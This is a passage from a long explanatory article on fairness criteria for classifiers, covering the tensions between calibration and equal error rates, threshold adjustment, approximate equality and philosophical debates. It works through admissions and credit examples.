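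### Perfect prediction, equal base rates and more than two outcomes

Perfect prediction removes only the conflict between separation and sufficiency. If the organisers could identify everyone who would succeed, their decisions would satisfy both. But they would accept 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, which violates independence.

A classifier can meet all three criteria when base rates are equal, but it may still fail any of them. The circles and squares in the first section, for example, had similar base rates but very different true positive rates. Kleinberg and colleagues note that giving everyone the shared base rate as their score satisfies all their conditions. Such a score is useless for choosing between people, so they treat finding the most accurate fair score as a separate problem.

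Independence and separation can also hold together if the outcome has more than two values. *Classification* credits Shira Mitchell and Jackie Shadlen with a counterexample for three values. Suppose the organisers record a fail, a pass or a distinction and, for each result, their rule accepts the same share of people in both groups.

| Result | Share of group A | Share of group B | Share accepted in either group |
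|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Pass | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Distinction | 40% | 10% | 90% |

The rule accepts 50 per cent of each group, so it satisfies independence as well as separation, and it clearly favours people who will do better. The acceptance rates are equal because group A has both more people with a distinction and more who fail, and these differences cancel out. With only two outcomes, no second difference could offset a difference in the share of positives. If the organisers counted both passes and distinctions as successes, the rule would accept 77 per cent of group A's successes and 54 per cent of group B's, violating separation.

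The next table shows which pairs of criteria can hold together in each case. Base rates differ in every row except the first.

| Case | Independence and sufficiency | Independence and separation | Separation and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect prediction | No | No | Yes |
| Random decisions | No | Yes | No |
| Three or more outcomes | No | Sometimes | Only if scores can rule out some outcomes |

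### Equal error rates from a calibrated score

The proofs assume that both criteria apply to the same score or the same decisions. *Classification* points out that a score can satisfy sufficiency while the decisions based on it satisfy separation. One way to achieve this is to set a separate threshold for each group, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states can equalise error rates. But two thresholds generally equalise only one of the error rates, and both are equal only where the two groups' ROC curves meet. To reach other combinations of equal error rates, the designer has to make some decisions at random.

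In the worked example, the organisers would have to choose some files at random because the score has only two values. They could accept a random 87 per cent of group A's strong files, all of group B's strong files, and a random one in six of group B's weak files.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 83% | 83% |
| False positive rate | 21% | 21% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |
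| Negative predictive value | 83% | 95% |

The original score is still calibrated and the decisions now satisfy separation. But the predictive values differ, as the third conflict requires.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that different thresholds are not always necessary. A designer can sometimes build a new calibrated score that gives equal error rates at one threshold for everyone. This is possible if there are decisions with equal error rates that also meet two conditions in each group:

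- The positive predictive value is at least as high as the threshold.
- The negative predictive value is higher than one minus the threshold.

The designer can then score each person by the success rate among members of their group who receive the same decision. In the example, accepted members of group A would score 80 per cent and rejected members 17 per cent. In group B, the scores would be 50 and 5 per cent. A lender or admissions officer who used only these scores and accepted everyone scoring at least 50 per cent would make the decisions in the table.

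This score is calibrated because it discards information. The organisers know that the 633 rejected members of group A with strong files have an 80 per cent chance of success, but the new score pools them with people who have weak files and assigns them all a 17 per cent chance.

The solution is also barely possible. In group A, no rule based on the files can make TPR more than four times FPR, so if group B has the same error rates, its positive predictive value cannot exceed 50 per cent. With any higher threshold, the only calibrated score with equal error rates would lead the organisers to reject everyone. Better information about the applicants would widen the range of possible thresholds. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method could remove the difference in COMPAS's error rates while keeping its scores calibrated, but they acknowledge that the predictive values would then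 differ between groups.

### Calibration with one balance condition

Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score can sometimes also satisfy a single balance condition, such as equal average scores for positives in each group. They also showed that this amounts to withholding information about randomly chosen members of the group with the better predictions. Those people receive their group's base rate as a score, regardless of their individual data.

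In the worked example, positives have an average score of 0.77 in group A and 0.65 in group B. To lower the average for group A's positives to 0.65, the organisers would have to give a score of 0.5 to a randomly chosen 44 per cent of the group. The score would still be calibrated, because half of the people who received 0.5 would succeed. But nobody in group B would gain, and the average score of group A's negatives would rise from 0.23 to 0.35, compared with 0.0875 in group B.

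No calibrated score can give negatives in both groups the same average here, even if scores are randomised. With the available files, group A's negatives must average at least 0.23, while group B's can average at most the base rate of 0.20, which they would all receive if the organisers ignored the files.

### Approximate equality

Designers rarely need exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (*The Possibility of Fairness*, 2023) argue that a difference between groups of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They calculated which combinations of error rates are possible within such margins and tested their conclusions on five real datasets. When they allowed a small margin, they found many models with nearly equal false negative rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values across groups, even when base rates differed moderately.

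They also found that more models met the criteria when fewer places were available. The worked example suggests one reason for caution. Suppose the organisers admit only applicants with strong files, randomly choosing 29 per cent of those from group A and 41 per cent of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 28% | 33% | 5 points |
| False positive rate | 7% | 2% | 5 points |
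| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The two groups are within 5 points of each other on all three measures, although their base rates are 30 points apart. The gaps are small largely because the organisers accept few people, which keeps the true and false positive rates low and leaves less room for the groups to differ. The organisers turn away about two thirds or more of the qualified applicants in each group. Unqualified members of group A are still more than three times as likely to get a place as unqualified members of group B, which a margin in percentage points does not show.

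Bell and colleagues began their analysis with accuracy instead of the positive predictive value, because the equations are simpler. They present this as a variant of the impossibility result, but accuracy and both error rates can be exactly equal across groups whatever the base rates. If a classifier rejects 10 per cent of positives and accepts 10 per cent of negatives in each group, its accuracy is 90 per cent in both. The impossibility result concerns predictive values, so we can learn little about it from results for accuracy.

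Their equations show only which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible. They can rule out a goal for given base rates and margins, but a possible combination may still require better predictions than the available features allow, so a designer has to test whether a suitable model exists.

Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved an approximate version of their theorem. As the permitted differences shrink towards zero, either the groups' base rates must move closer to equality or the score must move closer to perfect prediction. The findings of Bell and colleagues are compatible with this, because they used fixed margins that may be wide enough to allow imperfect models.

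In the worked example, suppose the score is exactly calibrated and positives have the same average score, y, in both groups. The gap between the groups' average scores for negatives is then the difference in their odds of being positive multiplied by (1 − y), or 0.75 × (1 − y). To keep this gap below 5 points, positives would need an average score of at least 0.93. Their average scores based on the present files are only 0.77 and 0.65, so the organisers would need much better information.

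### When people respond to the rule

All these results assume that base rates are fixed. But people may change their behaviour when they know how a classifier will treat them, for example by studying harder if qualifications are more likely to earn them a place. Morgenstern and Roth point out that a base rate reflects many individual decisions, and model how a classifier changes the incentives behind those decisions.

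*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) uses such responses to show that equal error rates and equal positive predictive values can hold together, even for groups that differ in the information available about them and in how hard it is for their members to change their behaviour. Chouldechova's identity still applies to the outcomes after people have responded, so the base rates must be equal by then unless the classifier produces no false positives or no true positives. The approach therefore depends on incentives strong enough to close the gap in base rates, and on outcomes that members of both groups can change.

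## What each criterion costs and how to choose between them

The course organisers make the fewest mistakes by admitting everyone with a strong file. This rule also satisfies sufficiency. To satisfy independence, equal opportunity or separation, the organisers have to turn away some strong files, accept some weak ones, or both.

### The price in the worked example

The original rule fills 5,200 places. The organisers can satisfy independence with the same number by accepting 52 per cent of each group. They would take 4,160 of group A's 4,800 strong files. Group B has only 400 strong files, so they would take all of those and 640 weak ones chosen at random. Of the 1,040 people admitted from group B, 352 would succeed, so the group's positive predictive value would fall from 80 to 34 per cent, while group A's would stay at 80 per cent.

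There are two simple ways to achieve equal opportunity. The organisers can raise group B's true positive rate to 96 per cent by accepting 80 per cent of its weak files. This takes 1,280 extra places, of which 64 go to people who would succeed, and lowers group B's positive predictive value to 23 per cent. Or they can lower group A's true positive rate to 80 per cent by rejecting 800 of its strong files. This turns away 640 people who would have succeeded and gives group B no extra places.

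The partly random rule from the previous section satisfies separation by giving both groups a true positive rate of 83 per cent and a false positive rate of 21 per cent. Among people who would succeed, it admits about 13 more from group B and about 507 fewer from group A than the original rule does.

| Rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Accepted and succeed | Accepted and fail | All mistakes |
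|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All strong files | 4,800 | 400 | 4,160 | 1,040 | 1,280 |
| Independence | 4,160 | 1,040 | 3,680 | 1,520 | 2,240 |
| Equal opportunity, accepting more of B | 4,800 | 1,680 | 4,224 | 2,256 | 2,432 |
| Equal opportunity, accepting fewer of A | 4,000 | 400 | 3,520 | 880 | 1,760 |
| Separation | 4,167 | 667 | 3,667 | 1,167 | 1,900 |

These rules fill different numbers of places, which makes them hard to compare. If the organisers had to fill exactly 5,200 places, they could admit at most 4,160 successful applicants with no constraint, 3,791 under equal opportunity, 3,719 under separation and 3,680 under independence.

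### Separate thresholds

The ROC curves show why separation leads to this rule. If the organisers accept only strong files, group A has a false positive rate of 24 per cent and a true positive rate of 96 per cent, while group B has rates of 5 and 80 per cent. For either group, both rates are 0 if the organisers accept nobody and 100 per cent if they accept everybody. By choosing some files at random, they can reach any point on the straight lines between these points.

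*Classification* explains that both groups can reach a combination of error rates only if it lies on or under both curves. The curves cross at a false positive rate of 21 per cent and a true positive rate of 83 per cent. Group A's curve is lower at false positive rates below 21 per cent, and group B's is lower above that. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the crossing is the best point the groups can share.

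To reach it, the organisers need very different thresholds. They reject some members of group A who have an 80 per cent chance of success and accept some members of group B who have a 5 per cent chance.

Thresholds can be closer together when scores take many values. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. A shared threshold of 0.50 gives them false positive rates of 26.7 and 9.3 per cent and false negative rates of 28.2 and 52.6 per cent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent and its false negative rate to 26.6 per cent, close to the first group's rates. But these figures imply that the second group's positive predictive value falls from 68.5 to about 54 per cent, and that the classifier misclassifies 27 per cent of its members, up from 22 per cent.

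Designers can also impose a criterion by transforming the features before training or by adding a constraint during training. Changing the thresholds after training works with any existing model. If the score is the best possible one, this method also gives the most accurate classifier that satisfies separation. Critics usually object that it openly treats people differently according to their group. Morgenstern and Roth note that the law forbids using group membership in many settings, including lending and insurance.

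Some people also object to the lottery. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook, defends random choice between people with equal claims when there are too few places. It finds lotteries easier to justify in hiring or lending than in pretrial detention, because an applicant who loses one can apply elsewhere. This defence covers the choice between two members of group B with weak files, but it doesn't explain why they should have a chance when members of group A with identical files have none.

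### The least that independence can cost

Some of the cost of independence would remain even if the organisers could predict perfectly. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that when a classifier accepts two groups at the same rate,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference in base rates

The proof takes two steps. A group's acceptance rate minus its base rate equals its false positives minus its false negatives, divided by its size. The error rate adds the false positives and false negatives instead of subtracting them, so it must be at least as large as the distance between the acceptance rate and the base rate. If both groups have acceptance rate a, their error rates therefore add up to at least

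|a − base rate of A| + |a − base rate of B|

This sum is smallest when a lies between the two base rates, where it equals the difference between them.

In the worked example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 per cent under independence, however good the files are. They add up to 22 per cent under the original rule (14 for group A and 8 for group B), so any rule that satisfies independence must do worse on this measure. With the actual files, accepting 52 per cent of each group gives error rates of 19 and 37 per cent.

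At least one group must have an error rate of 15 per cent or more, but the bound doesn't determine which one. Suppose the organisers could identify everyone who would succeed. Accepting 50 per cent of each group would lead to 600 mistakes, all about group B, while accepting 20 per cent of each would lead to 2,400, all about group A. An organiser who wanted the fewest mistakes overall would choose the first option, and every mistake would be about the smaller group.

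### When changing decisions is cheap

Meeting a fairness criterion adds fewer errors when many people are close to the threshold. Reversing the decision most likely to be correct for someone with probability p of success adds |2p − 1| errors on average. That is 0.6 for someone with an 80 per cent chance of success and 0.9 for someone with a 5 per cent chance, but only 0.02 for someone with a 51 per cent chance.

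Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, used this to find the fairest set of decisions within a given loss of accuracy. Their method reverses the decisions whose reversal narrows the gap most per expected mistake. On a credit dataset and a health dataset, it removed the difference in acceptance rates while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On census income data, the loss was slightly more than 2 points. In the worked example, which has no borderline files, achieving independence lowers accuracy by at least 7.2 points.

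These results show what is possible in principle, because Dai and colleagues allowed any combination of decisions, including some that no ordinary training method would produce. They also had to estimate each person's true probability with a model. They found that models chosen only for accuracy were usually much less fair than the fairest models of similar accuracy. This gap matters in the United States, where a company can be liable for a practice that harms one group more than another if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its business equally well.

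### Four ways to use a credit score

*Classification* compares the criteria using a credit score for 174,047 people, from 2003 data that the Federal Reserve published. The data cover 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian people. The score runs from 0 to 100, and a person counts as a negative if they had a serious credit problem, such as a payment at least 90 days late. As in the first section, a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good one earns.

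| Strategy | Thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The most profitable for each group | The true positive rate is twice as high for Asian people as for Black people |
| Single threshold | The most profitable one for everyone | More profit than separation |
| Separation | The most profitable that equalise both error rates | More profit than independence |
| Independence | The most profitable that equalise acceptance rates | The false positive rate is more than three times as high for Black people as for Asian people |

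The last three strategies come in the same order as in the worked example with 5,200 places. The textbook doesn't repeat the profit figures because the assumed costs were fairly arbitrary. It also warns that the comparison may overstate the cost of fairness, because the researchers had only summary statistics. They could change the thresholds but could not train a better score for each purpose.

### Careless hiring

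A decision-maker can satisfy a criterion and still treat a group badly. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that selects applicants from one group carefully and hires the same share of another group carelessly. The company satisfies independence, but its hires from the second group perform worse, and the group gets a bad reputation. If the course organisers chose their 1,040 people from group B at random, 208 would succeed, compared with 352 if they chose those with strong files first.

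The textbook compares this to the "glass cliff", in which struggling firms are more likely to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives, then replace them with white men when the firm does badly. The same thing can happen without malice if a company knows less about one group or has less data on it.

All three basic criteria also don't account for who applies. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that if a random half of a group decided not to apply, a classifier would still satisfy any of the criteria it satisfied before. The organisers could therefore discourage a random half of group B from applying without changing the rates.

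Adding more criteria does not fully solve the problem. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that if two groups' data differ, a classifier that passes a finite list of tests comparing group averages will always fail another one. Passing a checklist therefore can't certify that a classifier is fair. However, the theorem counts every statistical difference as a failure, including differences that nobody would consider unfair, so it still takes a moral argument to show that a failed test reveals unfairness.

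### Do unequal base rates justify unequal errors?

Defenders of a single threshold can argue as follows:

1. The score gives each person's true chance of success.
2. Each kind of mistake is equally bad for members of both groups.
3. If so, a fair decision-maker requires the same minimum chance of success from everyone.
4. When base rates differ, a shared minimum usually leads to different error rates.
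5. Unequal error rates can therefore result from fair decisions, so they are not unfair in themselves.

The first premise fails if the recorded outcomes are wrong for one group. The second can fail if, for example, detention before trial does more damage in one community than in another. The main moral disagreement is over the third, which bases fair treatment on what the decision-maker can see about people, even if that leaves capable members of one group worse off. The fourth is mathematical, and it needs the word "usually" because error rates also depend on how well the facts separate positives from negatives.

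Even if all its premises are true, the argument does not justify every gap. The organisers might be able to narrow a gap by gathering more information. The argument also does not cover why the base rates differ or whether anyone should change them.

### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives a detailed philosophical defence of this position. He argues that fairness depends on setting appropriate thresholds, which reflect how bad each mistake is:

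minimum chance = harm of a false positive ÷ (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative)

The lender's minimum of six in seven follows from this formula. Long considers calibration necessary for fairness when the harms are the same for everyone. Suppose a risk score of 8 meant an 80 per cent chance of a new arrest for white defendants but only 60 per cent for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would in effect be detaining Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants.

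He denies that equal false positive rates matter in the same way, and illustrates this with a teacher who grades two sections of a course. A positive here is a paper that deserves a B instead of an A. In each section, 80 per cent of the teacher's Bs are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
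| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. If the teacher had graded Section 1 more harshly, so that only 75 per cent of its Bs were correct, Filbert should prefer Section 2, although its false positive rate would still be higher.

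The example is flawed because the teacher's As are less reliable in Section 2, where 6 of 10 are correct, than in Section 1, where 18 of 20 are. But if 90 per cent of As were correct in both sections, the false positive rate in Section 2 would rise to about 49 per cent, so correcting the flaw widens the gap that Long wants to excuse.

He generalises from Filbert in three steps:

1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they belonged to another group.
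2. If a difference gives them no such reason, they cannot complain that it makes the procedure unfair.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first step depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine someone in the other group. If a capable member of group B with a weak file moved to group A and kept her file, the organisers would still reject her. If she kept only her ability and had the kind of file that capable members of group A usually have, her chance of rejection would fall from 20 to 4 per cent. The second comparison gives her a reason to prefer group A, and it seems more relevant if her file is weak because her school was poor.

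Long also argues that equalising false positive rates can require absurd decisions. Suppose a government gives money to people at high risk of a new arrest. Black defendants have the higher false positive rate, so equalising the rates by changing thresholds would make it harder for them to get the money. This is a good objection to adjusting thresholds automatically, but Long is wrong to say that equal rates always require different thresholds. Better information can also close a gap, as the interviews with group B did for true positive rates. The group with the higher base rate does not always have the higher false positive rate either, because a score that predicted that group's outcomes perfectly would give it a false positive rate of zero.

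He accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Detaining many harmless people can damage a whole community, and a high rate can encourage prejudice or indicate poor calibration. If each additional false positive does more harm in a group that already has many, the decision-maker should raise the threshold for that group.

### Who bears the mistakes

The textbook gives more weight to these effects. *Classification* acknowledges that equalising error rates can make predictions worse for some groups than they need to be. But it argues that separation draws attention to whom mistakes harm, often groups that have already suffered discrimination. Measuring error rates also gives decision-makers a reason to collect better data.

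*Relative notions of fairness* describes equal error rates as the hardest of the three basic criteria to derive from a moral principle, and relates them to a dispute about equality of opportunity. On a narrow view, decision-makers should treat people alike if they are similarly qualified now. On a middle view, they should also make some allowance for past injustice that affected people's qualifications. On a broad view, society should give people of equal ability and ambition equal chances throughout life. Employers, universities and lenders bear the cost of the middle view, while taxpayers bear the cost of the broad view.

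Equal error rates have some connection to the middle view, because a group's rate of wrongful rejection roughly measures the burden on that group, which can spread to families and neighbourhoods. The chapter gives less weight to unequal rates of undeserved leniency. For example, when courts grant bail to people who go on to reoffend, the danger to the public depends mainly on the total number of such mistakes.

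A decision-maker can't determine what to do from a gap in error rates alone. Suppose members of one group have less secure jobs and default on loans when they are unexpectedly laid off. If nobody can predict the layoffs, better data won't close the gap. The lender might close it by setting a more lenient threshold for that group, but would then treat people with the same score differently and could go bankrupt. The chapter suggests that when base rates differ so much that only such measures would help, the institution may need to stop using predictions for the decision.

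### Excusing a gap in proportion

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, propose a compromise. They imagine two groups, one in which everyone has a 51 per cent chance of reoffending and another in which everyone has a 49 per cent chance. If a court labels everyone above 50 per cent as high-risk, the false positive rate is 100 per cent in the first group and zero in the second. They consider a difference in risk of 2 percentage points too small to justify that gap in false positive rates, although a difference between 99 and 1 per cent might justify it.

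Their criterion for false positives is

gap in false positive rates ≤ λ × gap in average true risk among negatives

The designer chooses λ. If λ is zero, the error rates must be equal, and if it is very large, almost any difference in risk is enough to allow any gap in error rates. The criterion would allow the gap between the 51 and 49 per cent groups only if λ were at least 50, but a λ of about 1.02 would be enough for the groups at 99 and 1 per cent. A similar criterion applies to true positive rates.

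In the worked example, the average chance of success among negatives is 23 per cent in group A and 8.75 per cent in group B. The original rule's false positive rates differ by 19 points, so the gap meets the criterion if λ is at least 1.33. The same minimum applies to the gap in true positive rates.

Menghani and colleagues define λ as the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative, divided by the cost assigned to imbalance between groups. If each error is assigned a cost of 1, a λ of 1.33 means that imbalance is assigned a cost of 1.5. The formula makes the designer's priorities explicit, but people who disagree about fairness will choose different values of λ.

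### The case for giving up calibration

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen uses Long's argument to criticise calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90 per cent of qualified applicants and 90 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their gender.

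| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people judged qualified | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Unqualified people judged qualified | 32 of 320 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| Positive predictive value | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers identical applications under male and female names. Such a test would find no bias here, although the committee's verdict is much weaker evidence for a woman than for a man. Lippert-Rasmussen says that most people would not call the committee unfair to men. He then argues that three claims cannot all be true:

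- A lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring.
- Hiring and criminal sentencing do not differ in this respect.
- A lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing.

He defends the second claim by considering possible differences, such as the use of a computer or the fact that punishment harms people while a job benefits them. None seems to him to affect whether calibration matters. He therefore rejects the third claim, at least when different base rates cause the lack of calibration.

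Lippert-Rasmussen also adapts Long's argument about preferences. An unqualified man has no reason to wish he were a woman, because the committee would wrongly accept him 10 per cent of the time either way. Long and Lippert-Rasmussen reach different conclusions partly because Long's example holds Filbert's paper fixed across sections, while Lippert-Rasmussen's holds the man's lack of qualifications fixed.

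The hiring example shows the danger of demanding the most accurate decisions. A committee that took gender into account and tried to minimise mistakes would reject all the women, since even those who impressed it would have only a 27 per cent chance of being qualified. But the example gives less support to separate thresholds, because the committee achieves equal error rates by judging everyone the same way, while the organisers in the worked example can achieve them only by treating identical files differently. A test with identical applications would detect that difference in treatment.

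Lippert-Rasmussen is less sure of this solution than of the conflict between the three claims. He concludes that fairness can be a reason to equalise error rates even when that means sacrificing calibration. He does not claim that courts should do so, because they must also consider public safety and their own legitimacy.

### Bias in the opposite direction

Base rates can even make a process look biased in favour of the group that finds it harder to get in. Suppose the files in the worked example were slightly different and the organisers again accepted every strong file.

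| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Unqualified people accepted | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 160 of 1,600 (10%) |
| Accepted people who fail | 800 of 4,400 (18%) | 160 of 480 (33%) |

Both qualified and unqualified applicants from group B were less likely to get in than their counterparts in group A. Group B's students still failed the course nearly twice as often, because so many more of its applicants were unqualified. A teacher who saw only the people on the course might wrongly conclude that the organisers had lowered the standard for group B.

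As with the police searches described earlier, neither comparison proves that the organisers used different standards, because they accepted every strong file and no weak ones.

### Deciding or informing

Morgenstern and Roth recommend choosing a criterion according to how people will use the classifier. If it makes the final decision, its mistakes harm people directly, so they favour equal error rates. If it only informs someone who also has other evidence, they favour predictions that mean the same thing for every group.

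They also advise designers to keep the earlier predictions as accurate as possible and impose equal error rates only at the final decision. They prove that the most accurate rule with equal error rates still applies thresholds to each person's true chance of success, although the thresholds may differ between groups. Anyone who receives accurate probabilities can therefore apply the constraint later. If the organisers passed on only a list of acceptances and rejections, the recipient could not tell which of group A's rejected applicants had strong files.

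In practice, no one can check whether each individual probability is right, so Morgenstern and Roth suggest testing averages in many overlapping groups. A score is "multiaccurate" if its average in each group is close to that group's actual success rate. Algorithms can achieve this for very many groups, provided none is too small, because the amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

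The distinction between deciding and informing is not always clear. COMPAS scores inform judges' decisions, so this advice favours calibration. But if a judge detained nearly everyone with a high-risk label, the label would in effect determine who was detained, and the case for equal error rates would be stronger.

### A model in which base rates respond

Morgenstern and Roth support their advice about final decisions with a simple model of crime. They describe how a classifier changes people's behaviour, choose a social goal, in this case minimising crime, and work out which constraints help to achieve it. A positive is a person who commits a crime, and a false positive is an innocent person the court jails.

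Each person chooses between committing a crime, which is worth I, and a legal alternative, which is worth v. Legal opportunities differ between groups, so the distribution of v does too. Jail costs a person P. The court sees some evidence about each person and jails those against whom it is strong enough. A person then commits a crime if

v ≤ I − P × (1 − FPR − FNR)

The term in brackets is the difference between a guilty person's chance of jail and an innocent person's. A larger difference gives people a stronger incentive to obey the law. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the inequality holds, so the court can change the base rate by changing its error rates.

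Suppose I and P are both 10, and the court jails 80 per cent of guilty people and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The difference is 70 percentage points, so people commit crimes if their legal alternative is worth 3 or less. Now suppose the court accepts weaker evidence against a group with a high crime rate, and jails 95 per cent of its guilty members and 40 per cent of its innocent ones. The difference falls to 55 points, which makes obeying the law less worthwhile for that group, and members whose alternative is worth up to 4.5 now commit crimes.

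To minimise crime in either group, the court has to minimise the sum of its false positive and false negative rates. The evidence depends only on what a person did, so the best rule ignores group membership and gives both groups the same error rates. The base rates still differ because the groups have different legal opportunities. A rule that used group membership could therefore predict guilt more accurately, but it would weaken the incentive to obey the law in the group with fewer opportunities.

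Morgenstern and Roth call this a toy model. It assumes that people know the error rates and weigh the consequences rationally, and that everyone places the same value on crime and the same value on jail. Most importantly, it assumes that the evidence is equally informative about both groups, so the result would not follow if, for example, the police gathered evidence in a biased way.

That assumption holds for Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee but not in the worked example, where 96 per cent of group A's successful applicants have strong files, compared with 80 per cent of group B's. The model therefore does not justify setting separate thresholds for the two groups. Morgenstern and Roth conclude that people who design the evidence should try to make it equally informative about every group, because otherwise treating the same evidence the same way does not give everyone the same incentives.
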